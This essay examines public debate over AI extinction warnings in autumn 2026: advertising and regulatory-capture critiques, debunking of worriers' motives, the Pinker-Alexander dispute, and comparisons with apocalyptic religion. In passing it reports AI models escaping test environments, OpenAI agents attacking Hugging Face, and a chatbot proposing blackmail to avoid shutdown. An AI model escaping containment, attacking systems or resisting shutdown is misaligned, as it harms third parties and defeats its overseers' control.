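On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI for three years on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade ends. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private.

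Coxon's accusation was narrower than many headlines suggested. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he did not call the work fake. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but expected a race to force people to cut corners. He also told CNN that current models could not cause extinction. He reported his colleagues' beliefs and made a forecast, but revealed no misconduct.

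Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The next day Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. That evening the presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* said "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

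In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called on the industry to slow down. He began with the benefits he expects from AI, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He then argued that companies were improving AI faster than they were learning to control it. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) summarises his three steps: independent evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and wider global coordination. Amodei did not propose that companies stop training models.

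The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed a slower pace. Others did not. President Donald Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that companies already had strong incentives to make their systems safe. In China, the state-run *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto found that interpretations of Amodei's essay ranged from a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public to a proposal that did not go nearly far enough.

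Some critics thought the episode was staged. *Follow the Power*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, says that *The Wall Street Journal* published its story roughly 18 minutes before Coxon posted, and that professional advocates were among the first to share his thread. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, adds that a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon. If these details are right, Coxon or his supporters planned the publicity, as people who resign in protest often do, but the details don't show that Anthropic was involved.

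### Alarm as advertising

Nathan Hamiel, who writes about the risks of new technology, thinks AI companies like talk of extinction because it makes their products sound impressive. The argument in Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, has roughly these steps:

1. If AI could wipe out humanity, it must be extremely powerful.
2. Investors pay for power. In his words, "Powerful AI is profitable AI."
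3. So talk of extinction helps AI companies raise money.
4. The companies encourage such talk for that reason.

He adds that no company can risk staying silent, because if Altman said that OpenAI's technology could cause extinction and Amodei said nothing similar, OpenAI would seem to have the better models. Hamiel also finds it telling that Anthropic did not try to silence or contradict Coxon.

The third step is the easiest to check, and the evidence is mixed. AI stocks fell in the days after the warnings. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported that Anthropic's underwriters might lower their target or postpone the sale of shares. Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Yet in November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the biggest share offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The valuation fell to $1.3 trillion by the end of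 the first day of trading. Investors were still willing to buy, but nobody knows whether they would have paid more or less without the warnings.

Hubinger's statement doesn't fit the argument well. Saying that a product is powerful may attract customers, but saying that its makers have no plan for controlling its successors probably would not. Anthropic may have left Coxon alone because some of its own staff agreed with him, or because attacking him would have given him more publicity.

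Two other critics make arguments that don't depend on anyone lying. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks AI companies have drawn on old stories about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of "super-smart men" whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding. Politicians and journalists have few ways to challenge technologists, so they defer to these men when they say their inventions are dangerous. Ball suspects that the men now believe the myth themselves. He mainly questions their expertise, and quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

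Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declines to guess what the executives believe. She argues that they benefit from changing the subject to existential risk, which she calls "highly convenient" for them because their warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. The Zurich experiments suggest that headlines about extinction don't make individual readers less concerned about nearer harms, but executives might still hope for that effect, or their warnings might have it on politicians.

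### Alarm and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies get the rules for their industry to serve them instead of the public. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In a podcast that May, he had called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", but he thought Anthropic was exaggerating them far beyond the evidence to pursue an agenda.

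The argument begins with the claim that frightened voters and legislators accept rules they would otherwise reject. The Oxford experiment provides some evidence for this, since all three of its articles about AI catastrophe increased support for a federal regulator.

Critics also claim that safety rules are harder on small companies than on large ones. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only wealthy, established companies could afford to comply. Sacks objected in August 2026 to testing AI models before release. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues.

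Whether such rules protect large companies depends on how legislators write them. A rule that made every developer wait for approval would fit Sacks's description. But Jack Clark defended Anthropic's support for a California transparency law, arguing that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone. If only the largest developers have to comply, startups gain an advantage. Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption, which would let leading companies agree on a slower pace, is the part of his plan that looks most like a cartel. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption.

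Critics also question the evaluators. The American Conservative's article says that METR, a non-profit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that grant-maker, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties are a good reason to want evaluators with no links to the companies, but they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

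The capture argument is more plausible as a claim about Anthropic than about the industry as a whole. If strict rules protected all the leading companies, Meta and OpenAI should welcome them. Instead, both have backed super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, which accuse people worried about AI of promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic.

Even if Anthropic would benefit from regulation, that might not be why it issues warnings. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes a test of motive that Sacks proposed on 13 September. Since Anthropic and OpenAI are the leaders, he wrote, they should "go ahead" and slow down without asking anyone's permission. If they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick.

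The test is useful but less decisive than Sacks suggests. A company that believed its own warnings might still refuse to slow down alone, for fear that a less careful rival would overtake it. And if the companies did slow down, Sacks could still attribute it to self-interest, since he said that avoiding lawsuits and unreliable products was simply good business. Before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks. This is some evidence against the view that its leaders only wanted new laws, though two weeks is a short time.

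The capture and advertising arguments also partly conflict. Alarm that leads to restrictions should worry a company's investors, unless they expect the restrictions to hurt its rivals more.

### Warnings from people with less to gain

To speak out, Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and he told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. But he kept shares in OpenAI, which would also gain if alarm were good advertising for the industry. At Stanford in November, he called these shares "blood money" and then explained, "I like money, bro." After people ridiculed him online, he promised to donate the shares' full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

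If Coxon keeps his promise, he will have no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. He might still enjoy the attention, and Hamiel suspects that people who warn of doom keep producing whatever attracts an audience. Hinton is harder to accuse of seeking fame or promotion because he was already eminent when he resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

Other warnings come from people outside the companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told The Indian Express that the companies' work "could kill us all" and called for an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium on developing more powerful AI. Neither the advertising argument nor the capture argument easily explains his position, because a moratorium would be disastrous for the companies and he considers regulation insufficient.

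Outsiders aren't always independent, however. The newsletter Amuse on X reports that a fund associated with Jaan Tallinn, who led one of Anthropic's early funding rounds, has recommended large grants to several groups that spread Coxon's message, though it concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads one of those groups, the AI Futures Project, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he sees a "real risk" that many advocates are "too cozy" with the companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them.

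An independent speaker can also be wrong. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They observe that well-known scientists give the subject considerable legitimacy and media attention. Listeners who trust Hinton's motives still have to decide whether he is also an expert at forecasting extinction.

The warnings are also older than the companies. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky had written about the danger years earlier. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so these warnings can't have begun as advertisements for either. This counts against the claim under Ball's headline that the AI industry imposed the story, but not against his more careful claim that the industry exploited stories people already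 knew, since a company can use an existing idea to sell its products.

### Why so many people listened in September

Ball asks why Coxon's posts made such an impact when people had been saying similar things for years. He suggests they may have been the "final straw" for a public already uneasy about AI. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced within about a week of each other that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. A warning that AI might escape human control probably sounded more believable after that than it would have a year earlier.

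The incidents, the warnings and the news coverage also reinforced one another. Coxon and Amodei both cited the attack on Hugging Face as evidence, journalists covered Coxon partly because his posts had spread so widely, and his resignation prepared an audience for Amodei's essay. Nobody can say how much each contributed, because no pollster asked the same people the same questions before the summer's incidents, between the incidents and the resignation, and after the essay.

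The episode clearly captured people's attention, but this doesn't show what they came to believe. Answers to broad questions about AI, such as the Reuters/Ipsos question on its effect on society and the Quinnipiac University Poll question on its effect on daily life, had hardly changed. Neither question was about extinction, and opinion on that may have changed more.

Politicians mostly reacted as their earlier positions would predict. Sanders, who had already called for AI safeguards, saw the fact that AI's own builders feared it as a reason to believe the warning. The Trump administration already treated AI as a contest with China. Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest companies were begging the government to regulate them, according to a paraphrase in Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*. Sacks took the builders' fear as a reason to question whether Amodei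 should be running the company. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that Sacks told CBS News that Amodei should explain how to make AI safe or "step aside", and that the fear was "becoming a panic".

### Distrust of AI company leaders

In Quinnipiac's poll of 30 September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% answered none at all and 29% "not so much"). Another 21% had some trust in them, and only 3% had a lot.

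This distrust has not stopped people from worrying about AI. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. Since 73% and 74% add up to 147%, at least 47% of respondents were both concerned and distrustful. Some may have believed the warnings because they came from insiders, despite disliking those insiders. Others may have become worried because they distrust the people in charge of a dangerous technology.

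The question doesn't separate expertise from honesty, the two parts of credibility. A respondent who thinks Amodei understands AI but would say anything to win might give the same answer as one who thinks he is honest but doesn't understand AI well enough. The question also doesn't show whether people distrust leaders' warnings as much as their reassurances. Someone could believe a tobacco executive who said that cigarettes were deadly but not one who said they were safe.

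The Oxford experiment, the Zurich experiments and the message test by Trippenbach and colleagues can't settle this, because they varied the message but not the speaker. A new experiment could give some groups the same warning but attribute it to different people, such as the head of an AI company, an employee who had resigned and given up shares, or an academic with no ties to the industry. Other groups would read a reassuring text from the same speakers. The executive's warning should persuade readers less than the academic's if they believe that alarm is good for business, but it might persuade them more if they see it as an admission against the executive's own interest.

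### Paying influencers to spread warnings

Safety groups have also begun to pay people with large audiences to talk about AI. ControlAI, a British non-profit, received just over 8,000 views across all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. According to *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million views. An episode of the science show *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored received 1.8 million.

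The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, has funded 30 projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on such work. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made in that time was about AI's effects on society, which could include workplace automation as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, has an audience that is about 70% women, many of whom might otherwise never hear from the AI safety community.

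A popular creator usually has the opposite credibility problem from an AI executive. Viewers feel that they know and trust her, but she may have learned the subject only recently. Payment could weaken that trust if viewers think it influenced what she said. Several of the groups that pay creators exist to prevent catastrophe, so they have a strong reason to believe the message they are funding. But viewers can't tell from a sponsored video what the creator would have said without payment.

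Sacks has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative feelings about AI. The payments show that people worried about AI have an organised campaign, but not that it caused those feelings. Most Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, before the Future of Life Institute's programme began. Opponents of regulation also run paid campaigns, including a super PAC that Sacks recently launched, so funded messages from both sides are open to suspicion. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit for fairness and accountability in AI, says that the flood of money has polarised the field and left less attention for civil rights.

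Trying to attract viewers can also damage credibility. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched until a detail in Anthropic's research paper led him to replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder". The video then reached 10 million views. Any viewers who thought the title was exaggerated may have trusted the next warning less.

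Hank Green, the YouTuber behind *SciShow*, says he wants his viewers to hear a range of views about AI, and he has interviewed both critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He leans towards thinking it "silly" to expect AI to kill everyone, so a viewer who took the sponsored episode as his endorsement of that warning would have misunderstood him.

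## Whether the feelings behind a belief count against it

Some critics explain warnings about AI by what the speaker stands to gain. Others point to feelings, saying that worriers are anxious by nature, need something like a religion, or want the respect of friends who share the belief. Such an account becomes a debunking explanation when a critic uses it as a reason to discount the belief.

In October 2026 the blogger Zvi wrote in *AI #189* that his opponents' main strategy seemed to have become attacking the character of anyone connected with AI safety. Zvi, who is himself worried about AI, too explained his opponents' behaviour by their aims, as he thought they wanted to polarise the public.

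### The debunking argument

The argument usually has this form:

1. Worriers believe that superintelligence is dangerous because of an anxious temperament, a religious need or a wish for status in their group.
2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not superintelligence was dangerous.
3. So the belief deserves no weight.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a version based on status after seeing an advertisement for a residency for makers of AI risk videos. Clarke, in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, quotes him as calling the "inner party" of doomerism a "Berkeley lifestyle grift" and describing the "outer party" as young people who "believe the propaganda and ruin their lives". In his account, the first group profits from the belief and the second trusts the wrong people.

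A critic who attributes worry about AI to temperament would need to show that worriers were already more anxious than similar, unworried people before they heard the risk argument. Yudkowsky says he began without any anxiety about AI, which counts against that claim. A desire for status could explain the views of a researcher whose friends all work on AI safety. It is a weaker explanation for a worried engineer at a company where "doomer" is close to a slur, because she could gain more respect by keeping quiet.

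A fixed trait also can't easily explain a change of mind. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the three researchers who won the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers and that Bengio switched to activism the same year. AI changed that year, while their temperaments presumably didn't. Growing alarm among their colleagues may also have influenced them.

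The claim that anxiety would have produced the belief whether or not it was true is harder to support than it looks. Most anxious people would still be more frightened in a burning house than in a safe one. A critic would have to show that people who worry about superintelligence would be just as worried if, for example, developers could reliably choose and inspect an AI system's aims. Some might be, but many say they worry because developers can't do this.

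Evidence against one debunking explanation of a belief may not count against another. Alexander cites a discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei talked about the risk from superintelligence, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. That counts against a commercial motive but doesn't rule out anxiety, since an anxious man could have worried in 2013 as easily as in 2026, and Alexander describes Amodei in his OpenAI years as "anxious to the point of paranoia". Alexander thinks that Amodei is anxious and that the danger is real, and these views are consistent.

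Even if a critic established both premises, a listener would only return to whatever estimate of the risk she had before she learned what worriers believe. This wouldn't show that the risk is low, just as finding that a child's thermometer is stuck at 40°C doesn't show that the child is well.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim or an argument merely because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake that seized its own tail. A dream is a bad reason to believe anything about benzene, but that doesn't count against the ring structure, because chemists accept it on the basis of later evidence.

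Someone who says the risk argument fails because an anxious man came up with it commits the genetic fallacy. The argument includes the claim that avoiding shutdown would help an AI system with almost any aim. A listener can reason about that claim, look for counterexamples and examine what existing systems do, and what she finds won't depend on the mood of the person who first made it.

The origin of an argument can still be a reason to check it more carefully. An anxious person may collect every consideration that points to danger and forget the rest, so each step looks sound but the listener never hears the objections. She may also miss a flaw in a long argument. She can address both problems better by reading capable critics than by guessing at the author's psychology.

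### When the source matters

Most people cannot check the whole risk argument. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* describes the autumn of 2026 as an exceptionally difficult time for an average person to follow AI, because some smart people take the danger seriously and others call it nonsense. A reader in this position relies on testimony, believing something because someone else says it. The speaker's temperament then matters a great deal, as does any other influence on the testimony. Ball was dismayed that journalists had asked so little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. That is a fair complaint about anyone who simply repeated Hubinger's figure.

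An anxious temperament weakens an expert's alarm as evidence in the same way a financial interest does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an expert sounds the alarm with a probability of 0.9 when a danger is real and 0.1 when it is not. The alarm is nine times as likely if the danger is real, so it should multiply a listener's odds by 9. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a listener who starts at a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. After the alarm, the odds are 9 to 9, or 50%.

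Now suppose the expert is so anxious that he also sounds the alarm with probability 0.6 when there is no danger. His alarm then multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6).

| Listener's estimate before the alarm | After an alarm from the steady expert (odds × 9) | After an alarm from the anxious expert (odds × 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% |

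An anxious expert's warning about superintelligence is weak evidence of danger, but it still raises the estimate of the risk. It would deserve no weight only if the expert were equally likely to give it whether or not the danger was real. Critics who say that worriers are anxious have usually given a reason to give their warnings less weight, but not to ignore them.

Weak testimony can also add up. If six anxious experts reached their views independently, their combined alarm would multiply the odds by about 11, more than one steady expert's alarm would. If all six learned the argument from the same forum and trusted the same friends, their combined alarm might be little stronger as evidence than one anxious expert's. The AI safety community's insularity is therefore a better reason to discount its members' testimony than any one member's temperament.

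Alexander cites a survey of people outside that community. In 2024, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without ties to a company. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. These researchers had mostly gone into AI to study or build it, so they are unlikely to have entered the field because they were prone to anxiety. However, researchers with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

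A listener doesn't need to adjust for a speaker's feelings when she can check the argument herself. If a paranoid mathematician shows her a short proof and she can follow every line, his paranoia is irrelevant. She can check only part of the argument about the risks of superintelligence. She can think for herself about why an AI system might avoid shutdown, but she probably has to take somebody's word for how well developers can inspect their systems' aims.

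### The same test for people who are calm

People can also have motives to stay calm. Nobody wants to believe their children may die, investors in AI don't want regulators to slow it down, and a person who has spent years defending technological progress may be reluctant to think it could end in disaster.

Suppose a steady expert has a 90% chance of reassuring people when there is no danger and a 10% chance when there is. His reassurance divides a listener's odds of danger by 9. If another expert is just as likely to reassure people when there is no danger, but wishful thinking gives him a 60% chance of doing so when the danger is real, his reassurance divides the odds by only 1.5.

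Alexander hints at this sort of suspicion about LeCun in a parenthesis, mentioning that LeCun, unlike Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried. In the same essay, Alexander rejects this kind of explanation for people who are worried. It has the same weakness when applied to LeCun, who was dismissing such fears years before he founded the company, though he was then working for Meta. Hinton wasn't fully independent either, since he had only just left Google when he began his campaign.

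In *About that viral AI article*, published by Digital Liturgies, a book editor admits to "economic, ideological, and aesthetic biases" against AI hype. He earns his living from words and recoils from the world he thinks leading AI developers want. These biases might lead him to dismiss predictions about AI because he hopes they are false. But they could just as easily have made him terrified of AI, so they don't do much to explain the opinion he holds.

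His argument is that people have made such confident predictions before and nothing happened. Readers can assess this without knowing what he does for a living. In response to a similar argument, Freitas-Groff (2018) argues in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* that many mistaken predictions can't justify dismissing every such worry. A record of false alarms is a good reason to start with a low estimate of the risk, but new evidence can still raise it.

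Loyalty to a group can also influence people who play down the risk of extinction. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes a "nascent, identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about AI's existing effects on society and those most concerned about future risks. The conflict became visible when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause of at least six months in the training of the most powerful models, and many who worked on AI policy strongly criticised it. A researcher whose colleagues all study biased software could lose friends by taking the risk of extinction seriously, much as a safety researcher could by dismissing it.

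### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

In the autumn of 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in public about superintelligence and about whether one of them had been arguing fairly. Pinker had expressed doubts about AI catastrophes in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

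On 20 September Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a debate. In a second post he accused Pinker of making or spreading several debunking explanations: that worriers were scared only because they were male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" made them untrustworthy, and that they were paranoid.

Pinker refused the debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) describes competitive debates as a spectator sport that rewards "zingers and gotchas". He stood by his view that most doomer scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. He also wrote that he admired Alexander immensely, that he had never called him names, and that people shouldn't confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person.

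The distinction is sound, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint, because Alexander had objected to what Pinker said or shared about worriers as a group. The earlier *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) shows how the two kinds of criticism can mix. It quotes Pinker as saying that people who discuss the threat build long chains of abstract reasoning, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". This is a useful criticism of the argument. If an argument needs five independent assumptions, each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 33%, though a 33% chance of extinction would still be dreadful. But in the same passage Pinker remarks that the community shares members with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist movements, which had "jumped the shark". Membership in those movements has no bearing on whether the assumptions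 are true.

Worriers and their allies have attacked Pinker's character too. *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon’s hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019) quotes Torres, a scholar of existential risk, urging readers to search the book for "hidden — or perhaps intentionally concealed — errors". Any errors in the book would matter just as much if they were honest mistakes.

Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable" and would have enjoyed watching him squirm. He promised to answer Pinker's arguments before impugning his honour, so a reader can judge the answers without sharing his opinion of Pinker.

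Pinker argues, in a passage Alexander quotes, that worriers treat intelligence as a quantity of power that they can extrapolate from animals to humans to a superintelligence. Pinker sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others, and that can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander answered that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He sees no compelling reason to expect progress to stop just before the human level. He cited studies in which cognitive abilities correlate in rats, primates and birds, and added that the AI models that are best at translation are also best at sonnets and political forecasting. This is good evidence that it makes sense to call one system more intelligent than another. It has less bearing on Pinker's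 point about experiments, since even a very intelligent system might need months to run them.

Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, suggested that debates about IQ may have primed people to see intelligence as a single scale that runs across species and machines. Even if they did, the way to find out whether such a scale exists is still to look at the studies of rats and the comparisons between AI models.

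Alexander also listed doubts that Pinker had expressed about AI's progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2023, Pinker said of AI's abilities, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". If the list is fair, it is a good reason to give Pinker's forecasts less weight as testimony, though someone can underestimate AI's abilities and still be right about the danger. Alexander's remark that Pinker was "just being stubborn" is a judgement of character, which isn't needed to make that case. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson noticed something similar on both sides in 2022, when Pinker and several others were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

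Alexander had once recommended a cooler approach to readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI. In a passage that Stafforini reproduces in *Steven Pinker*, Alexander told them that respect was irrelevant and that they should treat Pinker as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas, opinions, and arguments". That is good advice for readers who can evaluate the arguments, but those who have to trust one of the two men need to know how reliable each is.

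On 23 November, Pinker published a much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and compares it with a comic song from 1959 about nuclear war. Pinker mocks the scenario there but treats Alexander politely. Pinker cites Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, between one in five and one in three, and notes that 2027, then about six weeks away, had been the authors' most likely year. The quoted passage puts the killing in mid-2030, so they can't have expected it in 2027.

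### The comparison with apocalyptic religion

Critics often compare people who worry about superintelligence to believers in the end of the world. An October 2026 piece from Arc Digital describes a small group that believes in an AI takeover "with a certainty and devotion resembling religion". The same piece mentions a warning that the chance of extinction is above 10%, a claim that falls well short of certainty.

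Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, makes the comparison in detail. Many religious prophecies share a structure of six parts, and Thelot finds each of them in stories about AI:

| Part | Religious version | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | A corrupt and disappointing world | Imperfect bodies and minds |
| Prophecy | A warning of a coming cataclysm | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
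| Tribulation | War, famine and disaster | Job losses and social upheaval |
| Existential risk | The final struggle between good and evil | A superintelligence that doesn't share human values |
| Intervention | A saviour | The researcher who solves alignment |
| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom | Abundance and digital life |

An anthropologist can study the culture around a belief without deciding whether it is true. Thelot goes further and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

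The resemblance becomes a serious argument when a critic combines it with the record of earlier prophecies. Thelot points to a list of more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world, none of which has come true. People apparently keep producing such stories without any real danger, perhaps because the stories give suffering a meaning and believers a special role. We would therefore expect another one whether or not superintelligence is dangerous, so its existence and popularity are very weak evidence of danger. Listeners also have reason to start with a low estimate of the danger, because earlier prophets seemed convincing to their followers too.

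The best reply is that true warnings can have the same structure. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and asteroids do hit the Earth. In the 1980s, scientists correctly warned that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase them out. That story also has a warning, a growing danger and a rescue by experts. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian summary of an essay in *The New York Times*, places AI in a long series of recent apocalyptic fears that also includes climate change, falling birth rates and Covid. According to the essay, however, some of these panics will prove more far-sighted than others. Covid did kill millions of people.

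The AI column of the table also combines the beliefs of different people. Enthusiasts such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil hope for freedom from mortal bodies and a digital paradise, while those who fear extinction are mainly worriers. Some people have both the hopes and the fear, but a worrier who expects everyone to die does not expect paradise. In the religious stories, the cataclysm is a necessary step towards a better world, whereas worriers want to prevent it. If resembling religion were enough to discredit the fear of extinction, it would also discredit the promise of abundance.

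Another reply is that nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so every such prediction that people can look back on will have failed, however good the evidence for it was. This is true, but it explains only some of the failures, because many of the prophecies were about events that people would have survived, such as the return of a messiah.

The failed prophecies are still a good reason to ask for strong evidence. Some religious groups have responded to a failed date by choosing a new one and believing as firmly as before. The comparison to these groups will seem much more apt if people worried about AI keep postponing the catastrophe and nothing that happens in AI could lower their estimates of the risk. It will seem less apt if they change their estimates when systems turn out to be easier or harder to control than they expected.

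### When fear is fitting

*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, suggests that readers notice "a frightened man and a calm man" without understanding what the two men disagree about. The men's feelings can't show which of them is right.

Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object is as the emotion presents it. Fear presents its object as dangerous, so it is fitting when the danger is real and the fear is in proportion to it. Suppose a nervous passenger is terrified on every flight, and one day an engine fails. Her fear is fitting that day, even though she would have felt it anyway. But because she is always afraid, the other passengers can't learn from her fear that something is wrong. A debunking explanation can therefore be a good reason not to treat someone's fear as evidence of danger, but it doesn't show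 that the fear is misplaced.

Fear can also be reasonable without being fitting. If a robber points a convincing toy gun at a shopkeeper, she has every reason to be afraid, although she is in no danger. If superintelligence turns out to be harmless, some people who feared it may have been in her position. Calm can also fail to fit. Sam Harris, for example, said that he couldn't feel the fear his own beliefs warranted.

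It is harder to judge whether an emotional response is proportionate for superintelligence than for an engine failure. The possible loss is enormous, but its probability is disputed and it may be years away.

### Informing people and manipulating them

A speaker who frightens people may also be informing them. Singal, for example, reports that OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. A reader may well find this frightening, but her fear is a response to information about how well a leading company controls its systems, and it should fade if she learns that the report was wrong.

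Manipulation produces fear by a method that would work equally well if there were no danger. A clear example would be a campaign video that cut from a friendly chatbot to a mushroom cloud without explanation, since the same technique could make people afraid of almost any technology.

Real cases are often less clear. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* describes a presentation in New York by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology. They opened by comparing AI with nuclear weapons in front of more than 100 leaders from media, government, philanthropy and business. The article objects that the analogy was "designed to evoke fear". That alone doesn't make it manipulative, because a doctor who shows a smoker a scan of her damaged lungs also means to frighten her. The comparison would be informative if the speakers explained what the two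 technologies have in common, such as competition between states, and where they differ, but manipulative if they relied on memories of Hiroshima to persuade the audience. The article also complains that the analogy left out nuclear power's benefits, and leaving out relevant facts can mislead an audience even if everything the speaker says is true.

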